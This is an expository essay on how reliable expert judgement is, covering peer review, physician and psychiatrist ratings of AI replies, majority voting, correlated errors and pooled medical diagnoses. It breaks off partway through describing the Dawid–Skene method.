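Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. This overlap gives a rough estimate of the share of points worth making that a reviewer finds, because a reviewer who independently finds a quarter of them should also find about a quarter of those a colleague made. The estimate is close to the 29% in the BMJ experiment, although it comes from different journals and involves no planted errors. It could be too high, since reviewers tend to find the same easy points, or too low, since some criticisms are matters of taste that a colleague would not share.

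A single AI model also raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, so for this purpose it was about as useful as a second human. Three models together raised 46%. If they had missed points independently of one another, they would have raised about 61%, so a good part of what one model missed the others missed too. (Another AI model did the matching of criticisms. It was right on 93% of a sample that people had matched by hand.)

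About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, though somewhat fewer were of high significance. The models were especially good at tedious checks. In a paper on using neural networks to calculate the behaviour of electrons, GPT-5.2 found that an equation in the text did not match the algorithm, and used the paper's code to show why this mattered. The scientist judging the review was impressed, and admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes so long.

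The models often made mistakes because they lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce the analysis. A physicist replied that the collaboration at CERN keeps this material internally and that nobody expects authors to release it. The models also criticised papers for omitting things that were there. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China had failed to correct a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text. A specialist can quickly dismiss either objection, but an editor from another field might need an expert to judge the criticism as well as the paper.

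### Predicting which work will matter

Whether reviewers recognise good work is harder to test than whether they catch errors, because researchers can plant errors in a manuscript but not discoveries. Researchers usually rely on later citations as a measure of quality. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 NeurIPS submissions with the number of citations each paper had received about seven years later. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result.

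For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence could trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for these the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

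Some of that contrast arises because the accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score, and a correlation, like the ICC, shrinks when the scores are close together. If scores follow a bell curve and have the same relationship with citations at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among the bottom three-quarters corresponds to about 0.15 in the top quarter. The observed 0.05 is lower than that, but by only about two standard errors. Publication may also have widened the contrast, if the better-scored rejects went on to appear in more prominent places and gained extra citations as a result. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the scores predicted little among accepted papers, but only weak evidence that reviewers have a special difficulty judging strong papers.

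Reviewers also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Those answers predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

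A similar dispute arose over NIH grants. In 2015 Li and Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants that the agency had funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, where lower is better. A score one standard deviation worse, about 10 points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even among applicants with similar records from similar institutions. The panels therefore seemed to learn something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

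Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants with scores of 2 or better had significantly more citations than the rest.

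The narrower range explains part of the difference. The scores that Fang and colleagues kept were a little over half as spread out as the full set. If the relationship is linear, restoring the full range would raise the share of variation explained from 0.8% to about 2.5%. That is still very little, but it does not contradict Li and Agha, because citations vary so much between grants that a real average difference is almost useless for predicting a single grant's citations. The average grant in their data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations.

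Neither analysis covers applications the NIH turned down, because a grant itself helps a researcher publish. The analyses therefore don't measure how well panels screen out bad proposals, which may be what panels do best. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones.

Citations are also a weak measure of quality. They depend on the field, the age of the paper and how well known its authors are, and they do not reflect a method's use in industry or its influence on government policy. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations whether or not the panels judged well. Reviewers may also not have been trying to predict citations. NeurIPS asked reviewers to assess rigour, clarity and originality as well as importance, and a rigorous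 paper on an unfashionable problem can deserve a high score and receive few citations. A low correlation could therefore mean that reviewers are poor judges, that citations are a poor test of their judgement, or both.

Fang and colleagues suggest that panels identify the best 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities. This would save effort and lose little if citations capture what the NIH wants from research, but if panels recognise merit that citations miss, a lottery would discard that information.

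## Why experts disagree about AI output

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their chest hurts when they climb stairs, and the chatbot suggests seeing a doctor within the week. One physician judges the reply safe and another judges it unsafe. At least four things could explain this:

- *Random inconsistency.* The second physician was tired and would have called the reply safe the next morning.
- *Missing or ambiguous information.* The user did not give an age. One physician imagined someone of 25 and the other someone of 70.
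- *Unequal knowledge.* The user mentioned a migraine drug, and only the second physician knows that it can narrow the arteries of the heart.
- *Different standards.* Both physicians expect the same consequences from the reply, but one thinks a chatbot should send everyone with chest pain to hospital, and the other thinks so many false alarms would do more harm than good.

The two marks on the form look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. A larger panel averages out the effects of tiredness, but it can't supply the user's age. If more and less cautious physicians vote, the result only shows which group has more members.

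### Random inconsistency and other kinds of noise

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in professional judgement. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies their categories to medicine. *Level noise* is variation in judges' average scores, as when one physician is harsher than another across cases. *Pattern noise* is variation in how particular judges react to particular cases. A generally lenient physician might be strict about chest pain after once missing a heart attack. Some of this variation is stable, so the same physician would react the same way next year. The rest is *occasion noise*, caused by passing circumstances such as fatigue or time pressure.

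Occasion noise is random inconsistency. Level noise and stable pattern noise could each come from missing information, unequal knowledge or different standards, so measuring them shows the form of a disagreement but not its cause.

To measure occasion noise, researchers have to ask the same expert about the same case twice, and they seldom do. Dlugos and colleagues describe one study in which surgeons gave opinions on 19 cases and later reviewed the same cases again. For 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports similar inconsistency among experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. These shares are all multiples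 of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.

More experts do help with random inconsistency, because averaging their verdicts adds precision.

### Where 186 physicians disagreed

The most detailed evidence about AI output comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. Physicians read a model's reply and marked whether it met a criterion, such as one about referring emergencies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each with one criterion applied to one reply. Nearly all the cases were judged by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

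The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, but 77% of their judgements were passes, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two physicians who passed replies at random at that rate would split on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. Cohen's kappa is therefore about 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36. It may be slightly higher, because a few cases had more than two physicians and so more chances to split. The estimate is close to the 0.33 and 0.34 for the NeurIPS committees, although the physicians were only checking replies against written criteria.

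Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the verdicts came from. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of it, so there was very little level noise. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual pass rates lowered the share of split cases by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation, and Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise.

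The 81.8% figure overstates the noise because the statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion, but none for real differences between cases. If every physician agrees that one reply meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference is also counted in the 81.8%.

The kappa of 0.36 allows a rough correction. It means that physicians judging the same case share about 36% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion accounts for about 16 percentage points of this, and differences between cases that the physicians agreed on account for the other 20 or so. This lowers the estimate for noise other than level noise from 82% of the variation to about 61%. That is still by far the largest part, and adjusting for harsh or lenient physicians would not reduce it.

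No physician graded the same case twice, so how much of the 61% is occasion noise is unknown, and it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, a pathologist's second diagnosis matched the first only 53% of the time.

### Missing information

A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the uncertainty was purely medical, meaning that more information from the user would not have resolved it. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded.

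Real medical uncertainty made no difference to whether the physicians disagreed, probably because they could agree that the evidence was unclear and therefore that a good reply would admit this. But when the user has left out an important fact, each physician has to guess it, and they may guess differently.

The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so missing context is far from a full explanation. The groups may also have differed in the criteria the physicians applied. Physicians split most often on criteria about whether the model sought more context (30.0%), and these naturally apply to conversations with missing context. Some of the effect may therefore come from criteria that are hard to judge.

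*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that the material itself can cause disagreement. The study compared language models with three people who had sorted the same texts into categories. The models agreed with a person much less often on texts that had divided the other two people. That could be partly automatic, since a text that divides two people will often also divide a third person and a model. But different models also disagreed with one another more on these texts, and most models were more likely to change their answer after a small change to the prompt. Tired or careless people could not have caused that, so the texts or the sorting instructions were probably ambiguous.

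When experts disagree because a case leaves out facts, the remedy is to supply those facts or tell every judge what to assume. Adding more experts doesn't help much. If ten physicians each imagine a different patient, their average verdict will be steady, but it will combine judgments about different patients. A larger panel is somewhat more likely to include someone who notices that a fact is missing, which is useful if the panel can send the case back.

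### Unequal knowledge

If experts disagree because one of them knows more, the others could change their minds if they learned what that expert knows. The obvious remedy is to choose members who know the subject and have them inform the rest. Adding experts helps only if a new member has the missing knowledge and the panel gives it enough weight. Under majority rule, adding five more physicians who know nothing about the migraine drug would make the panel worse.

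There is little evidence that choosing specialists reduces disagreement. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed about as often on cases in their own speciality as on cases outside it. Borgohain and Mariathas's test of this was weak, because they had to guess each physician's speciality from the cases the physician had received. In the Norwegian grant data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed more than general panel members.

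Expertise can also reveal disagreements that less informed judges would miss. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) tested this on AI judges by having them draw on expert knowledge when they wrote their scoring criteria. Agreement rose in fields with shared professional standards, such as conventions for citing sources. It fell slightly for literature, where the better-informed judges differed over whether a Gothic horror story should aim for dread or psychological ambiguity. People may not behave like AI judges, but two novelists could plausibly disagree about a story more than two casual readers who only checked its grammar.

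### Three psychiatrists and three standards

The clearest case of experts with different standards comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four AI models had written to invented messages. The messages covered problems from ADHD to psychosis and ranged from mild to severe. After practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists separately scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

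The psychiatrists agreed very little. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09, for whether the reply made clear the limits of what an AI can do, to 0.30, for active listening.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On replies that might support suicidal thoughts, their scores were on average 0.60 points from the midpoint of the three, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. The figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations was also 0.60, and marginally higher before rounding. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point, and it doesn't prove that the psychiatrists were less reliable about suicide, because those replies may have varied more in quality.

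The experts disagreed over the limits of AI because they held the replies to different standards. Expert C, a psychiatrist, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Expert A gave nothing below a 3. In interviews afterwards, C explained that a reply got a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This is level noise, but it comes from a difference of principle rather than a harsh temperament.

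Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.20. A constant gap between judges can make alpha negative on its own, so the negative value does not establish Jafari and colleagues' inference that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. Psychiatrist C gave almost every reply the same score, so C's scores could hardly have fallen when psychiatrist A's rose.

The interviews revealed three broader outlooks. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. Expert B looked for empathy and practical next steps, because a user who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not try again. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances and gave the lowest scores. B also said that when information is missing, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

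These outlooks fit some of the scores better than others. C gave the highest scores of the three on the two scales for potential harm. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most harm, which would suit a strict judge. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that C saw the least harm.

With only three raters, the study can show that such differences exist, but not much more. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate the outlook from that person's other habits. Three more psychiatrists might all have agreed with A, or might have brought three new outlooks. The interviews took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have partly constructed their philosophies to explain scores they had already given. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement could be occasion noise. Jafari and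 colleagues accept that other panels need to repeat the study, and call their result an existence proof.

When experts apply different standards, adding more of them makes the average score more stable but not more meaningful. If one expert gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2, the average is 3, a score that neither thinks it deserves. A panel of 50 psychiatrists could estimate how many hold each standard, which would be useful, but whoever uses the verdict would still have to choose between the standards. Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would resolve the disagreement.

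Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their standards before they start, but experts may not be able to state them fully. Lin and colleagues tried to make a language model imitate nine experts' scores for the business proposals. Adding each expert's own account of the criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. The model was small and the experts wrote their accounts after scoring, so the result may reflect a poor method more than standards the experts couldn't state.

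### Why some panels agree much more

Experts can largely agree on ratings related to suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same answer on three-quarters of the ratings.

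The clinicians had a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. They also trained beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The form even decided the question that had divided the psychiatrists, since it counts failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI as a minor fault. C and A could have used this form and agreed, whatever they thought of the rule. (All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that employed several of the researchers, so they may have had similar outlooks to begin with.)

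Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, took the same approach to AI answers about the news. Senior experts wrote detailed editorial standards, and two other experts then applied them. On new examples, alpha was 0.83 for classifying the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral and 0.65 for which way a biased answer leaned. People often disagree about what neutrality means, but the senior experts had already settled many of these disputes in the standards. Under the standards, for example, a model that refuses to argue a side when asked has failed to be neutral.

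Standards like these move the disagreement from the people who apply them to the people who write them. The resulting agreement shows that experts can follow the standards, but not that the standards are right. Goldfarb and colleagues revised their standards whenever alpha fell below 0.67, which removes real ambiguities but could also remove important considerations that are hard to apply consistently. They acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere.

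Other high figures are due partly to how agreement is reported. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, had five senior specialists score diagnoses and prescriptions by 16 AI models and 60 physicians. The ICCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, but they are for the average of the five specialists' scores. If the average of *k* judges' scores has an ICC of *R*, a single judge's ICC is *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*), or 0.37 to 0.76 here.

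The table compares this study with the psychiatrists' study and two others. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists rated AI answers about sexually transmitted infections. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored AI diagnoses of short written cases. Where a study gives only one of the two figures, the other comes from the formula.

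| Study | Experts averaged | ICC of the average | ICC of one expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 | 0.22–0.56 | 0.09–0.30 |
| Xie and colleagues, all reports | 5 | 0.75–0.94 | 0.37–0.76 |
| Xie and colleagues, physicians' reports only | 5 | 0.64–0.90 | 0.26–0.64 |
| *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* | 2 | 0.88–0.97 | 0.79–0.95 |
| *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* | 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

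Even with everything in the same units, single experts in the last two studies agreed far more than the psychiatrists did. (Some published figures also depend on a generous definition of agreement. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), clinicians ranked six AI answers from best to worst, and two clinicians counted as agreeing about an answer if their ranks were no more than one place apart. Clinicians ranking at random would do that 44% of the time.)

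In most of the tasks with high agreement, the experts had something to check the work against. A written case usually has an intended diagnosis, and many questions about infections have standard answers. The specialists in Chinese medicine had each patient's record, including the actual diagnosis and prescription. In the other studies, the form or the editorial standards served a similar purpose.

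A wide range of quality also raised the ICC in the Chinese medicine study. Some of the models were terrible, and one gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis. A single specialist's ICC was 0.65 for prescriptions by AI but about 0.29 for prescriptions by physicians, which were presumably more alike in quality. The lower figure is similar to the ICCs for journal referees.

High agreement on easier tasks is a poor guide to how a panel would perform on work that is too hard for one expert. Such work seldom has a known answer or a settled standard, and the best AI-written plans may all be fairly good.

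### Research ideas in Ideation Arena

When experts judge research ideas, nobody knows in advance which ones will work. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons from 105 computer scientists, who judged pairs of AI-generated research proposals without knowing which systems had written them. Experts who judged the same pair gave the same verdict on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, yet alpha was 0.61. Those figures are hard to reconcile unless most disagreements were between a win and a tie, and experts rarely chose opposite winners.

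The ranking of the AI systems was much more stable than the individual verdicts. When Chen and colleagues recalculated it with a random half of the experts, the new ranking had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. Each system was in more than 400 comparisons, so much of the disagreement averaged out. Adding experts is therefore much more useful for finding out which system's proposals researchers generally prefer than for deciding whether one particular proposal is good, unless dozens of experts read that proposal.

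A ranking can be stable and still reflect an error that the experts share. When two systems had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons, depending on the quality they were judging. Rankings adjusted for length correlated with the originals at only 0.75 to 0.88, so the adjustment changed them far more than leaving out half of the experts did. Longer proposals may deserve to win, since they tend to give more detail about methods. But if the experts favored length for its own sake, recruiting another 105 of them would not have revealed the error.

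## Combining separate judgements

Averaging several experts' scores removes some of the random inconsistency between them. If a single expert's score has an intraclass correlation (ICC) of *r*, and *k* experts score every work with independent errors, averaging divides the judges' share of the variation, 1 − *r*, by *k*. The reliability of the average is then *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

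reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For journal referees, whose mean ICC was 0.34, averaging three scores gives a reliability of 0.61 and averaging ten gives 0.84. A journal would need about 18 referees per manuscript to reach 0.90, and 37 to reach 0.95. The second referee raises reliability by 0.17, but the tenth raises it by less than 0.02.

Averaging referees' scores improves reliability but not necessarily validity, because it preserves any bias the referees share. Suppose half of the variation they share comes from manuscript quality and half from a common preference for long manuscripts, and that length is unrelated to quality. Quality then accounts for 17% of the variation in one referee's scores, 30% in the average of three and 42% in the average of ten. Adding referees can never raise that figure above 50%, although reliability keeps rising towards 1. An editor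 with ten referees would see a reliability of 0.84 and have no sign that half of it came from the preference for length.

### When a majority is more accurate than its members

Many panels must give a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a proof is sound, and they often decide by majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about the accuracy of such votes. He assumed that one of the two verdicts is correct, that every judge has the same probability *p* of choosing it, and that the judges err independently. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Both results reverse if *p* is below one half, so enlarging the panel then makes the majority less accurate.

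The calculation for a small panel is simple. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, all five are right 17% of the time, exactly four are right 36% of the time and exactly three are right 31% of the time. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. The same method, for odd-sized panels that can't tie, gives the other figures:

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 | Majority of 101 |
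| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 84% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 59% | 65% | 84% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 2% |

A majority vote among 101 judges who are each barely more accurate than a coin flip is as reliable as one among five good judges. But when five judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

An expert who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question should be right about half the time. Experts do worse than that when the work misleads them, as an elegant proof with a subtle gap might. For example, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals, mostly gallery managers, to estimate the prices of 90 twentieth-century works. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. Taking a majority vote made this worse because it counted the same knowledge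 once for each professional. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that every judge is equally accurate, but one panel member may be competent to judge work that most of the others are not. Suppose a specialist who is right 95% of the time sits with four colleagues who are each right only 40% of the time because the work misleads them. The majority is right 51% of the time. If the four colleagues guessed at random, the majority would be right 67% of the time. In either case, the specialist should decide alone if the panel can identify which member that is.

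A more basic limit of voting is that the majority is right about a particular work only if more than half of the panel had already reached the right verdict on their own. Over many works, a panel of mediocre judges can be much more reliable than any of its members, but voting doesn't combine what the judges know. If some doctors know only which doses of a drug are tolerable and the others know only which are effective, their vote can't produce the verdict that no dose is both.

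### Errors that members share

Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions, even for experts who never speak to one another, because some works are harder to judge than others. Suppose three-quarters of works are ordinary and the rest are deceptive, and each judge is right about 85% of the ordinary works and 25% of the deceptive ones. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 76% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. The majority is right about roughly 97% of the ordinary works but only 10% of the deceptive ones. The panel is therefore more accurate than a single judge overall, but less accurate on the deceptive works, which are the ones for which someone might convene a panel.

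Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For averages, the size of that smaller number takes only a few steps to work out. Suppose *k* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *c*. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)/*k* times that of one judge. For *m* independent judges it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

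*m* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

| Judges on the panel | Effective number if *c* = 0.1 | If *c* = 0.3 | If *c* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*c* independent experts, where *c* is the correlation between its members' errors. Four experts with independent errors would therefore be more accurate than any number of equally good experts whose errors correlate at 0.3. Once a panel has a few members, an organiser gains more by adding someone who makes different mistakes than by adding another person with the same training.

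The denominator is the same as in the Spearman–Brown formula, with *c* in place of *r*. Two judges' scores for the same works can correlate because both reflect the works' real quality, which is good, or because the judges share an error, which is bad. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes, so estimating *c* requires trustworthy reference answers.

In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had such answers for lung cancer. In two experiments at a large Chinese teaching hospital, 576 medical novices learned to diagnose the disease from CT scans.

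The experiments showed that advice from the same AI can change how much people's errors overlap. He and colleagues found that novices who trained with AI assistance became more accurate individually, but shared more errors than novices who had the assistance only while diagnosing. In the second experiment, though, novices who used AI on earlier cases shared fewer errors on later cases that they diagnosed without it. A hospital that gives every panel member the same assistant could therefore make their errors more alike or less alike, depending on when they use it.

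### Pooled medical diagnoses

Medicine offers some of the best evidence about combined judgements, because a biopsy or later tests often show what was wrong with the patient. Researchers can collect independent diagnoses of the same cases, combine them into simulated groups and count how often each group would have been right.

*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) simulated group decisions using 16,813 separate readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. The average radiologist called back 76.2% of the women with cancer for further tests, along with 33.6% of the women without it. The simulated groups used a *quorum rule*, calling a woman back if the share of radiologists who wanted to do so reached a set threshold. With a suitable threshold, a group of five could detect 86.1% of cancers while raising about as many false alarms as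 one radiologist. With a higher threshold, it could detect about as many cancers as one radiologist while calling back only 22.6% of the women without cancer. The gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

These are large improvements, but they would have been larger if the radiologists' errors had been independent. A simple majority of five would then have detected 91% of cancers and raised false alarms for only 21% of the healthy women. The real groups probably fell short because some tumours are hard for almost every radiologist to see, and some harmless shadows look suspicious to almost all of them.

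On average, the groups outperformed their own best radiologist. But Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, showed that a group outperformed its best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate. When their accuracies differed too much, the group did worse than its best doctor alone. The researchers studied breast and skin cancer, and tried both majority voting and adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis. Their data consisted of more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*.

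If three doctors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, which is better than any of them alone. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, their average accuracy is still 70% and the majority vote is right 79% of the time, but that is 11 percentage points worse than the best doctor alone. Panels for work that spans several fields will often resemble the second group, because only one member specialises in each part of the work.

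Most diagnoses involve choosing among several possibilities. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students submit ranked lists of possible diagnoses. The study combined the lists by giving a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place and so on. An individual's top three diagnoses included a correct one in 62.5% of cases. The combined top three did so in 75.0% of cases for groups of two, 80.3% for groups of five and 85.6% for groups of nine.

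Part of that gain may come from the length of the lists, because someone who enters a single diagnosis has one chance to be right, while a combined list usually has three. List length can't explain all of it, since groups of nine still outperformed individuals by 19.7 percentage points when Barnett and colleagues counted only one diagnosis from each person and one from the group.

Groups of non-specialists even beat single specialists in the specialists' own fields. Two non-specialists reached 77.7% and nine reached 85.5%, compared with 66.3% for one specialist. But a single non-specialist reached 63.9%, so these cases hardly required a specialist, and the result is not good evidence that a panel can judge work beyond its members' competence. The gap between individuals was wider in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, where single non-experts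 correctly identified 58.6% of skin lesions and single experts 68.4%. Groups of eight non-experts reached 68.5%, about the same as one expert.

Combining judgements works better on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no questions, because people who are wrong often give different answers. Suppose five doctors, working independently, each have a 40% chance of naming the right disease, and no two wrong answers ever match. At least two of the five will name the right disease 66% of the time, and no other disease will get two votes. On a yes-or-no question, the same five doctors would reach a correct majority only 32% of the time. This is a reason to ask a panel what is wrong with a piece of work, and not just whether to accept it. The advantage disappears if the doctors who are wrong all name the same disease.

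### Adding AI to the group

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested whether AI models make different mistakes from physicians. They used 2,133 text cases from the same platform, for which physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of diagnoses. Five language models each listed the five most likely diagnoses for each case. The researchers then combined the lists, weighting each model and the physicians as a group by their accuracy on other cases.

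Mixed groups were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone. Replacing one physician in a group with the best or second-best model raised the group's accuracy. Even the worst model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little.

The physicians and the models often listed correct diagnoses that the other had missed. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians had listed it in 55% to 65%. A single physician missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and a model had listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

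The physicians' and models' errors were still far from independent. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so if the errors had been independent, they would also have listed it in about 51% of the cases a model missed. The models resembled one another more closely than they resembled the physicians, especially when they were wrong. A panel of several AI models is therefore likely to have fewer effective members than it appears to.

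All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much stronger. Adding physicians helped the weakest model most and the best model least, so physicians would probably add less to a model today. They might still help when they and the model make different mistakes, but the 2025 results can't show how common such cases are now.

### Finding the members who know

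If a panel knew how accurate each member was, it could give better judges more weight. For a yes-or-no question with independent errors, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and Wolf and colleagues used this rule for the radiologists. A judge who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote seven of the second kind. A judge who is right half the time gets 0, and one who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so the panel treats that judge's vote as weak evidence for the opposite verdict. These weights would raise the accuracy of the panel of one specialist and four misled colleagues from 51% to 95%.

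Weighting the radiologists' judgements improved accuracy only slightly, probably because the radiologists were fairly similar. Weighting matters more when panel members differ, but then someone has to find out which members to trust.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed testing the experts. In his *classical model*, the organisers ask numerical questions whose answers they know but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it has a 50% chance of exceeding, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

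Suppose an overconfident expert gives ranges so narrow that six answers fall below them and six above, with the other eight split evenly around the middle. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance only about once in a million times. That probability is the expert's calibration score. The organisers multiply it by a score for how informative the ranges are to get the expert's weight, so that experts can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

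Cooke's method weights experts by demonstrated judgement rather than seniority or confidence, but it works only if the test questions resemble the real question. An oncologist who predicts the results of standard treatments well may be no better than her colleagues at judging an AI's plan for an untried drug combination. When a kind of work is too new or too hard for anyone to have reliable answers, nobody can write good test questions for it.

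Dawid and Skene, two statisticians, published a method in 1979 that needs no known answers. It requires several people to judge many of the same works, and it estimates their accuracy from the pattern of agreement:

1. Take the majority verdict on each work as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error, such as accepting a bad proof, by comparing the judge's verdicts with the provisional answers.
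3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each work is good, giving accurate judges more influence.
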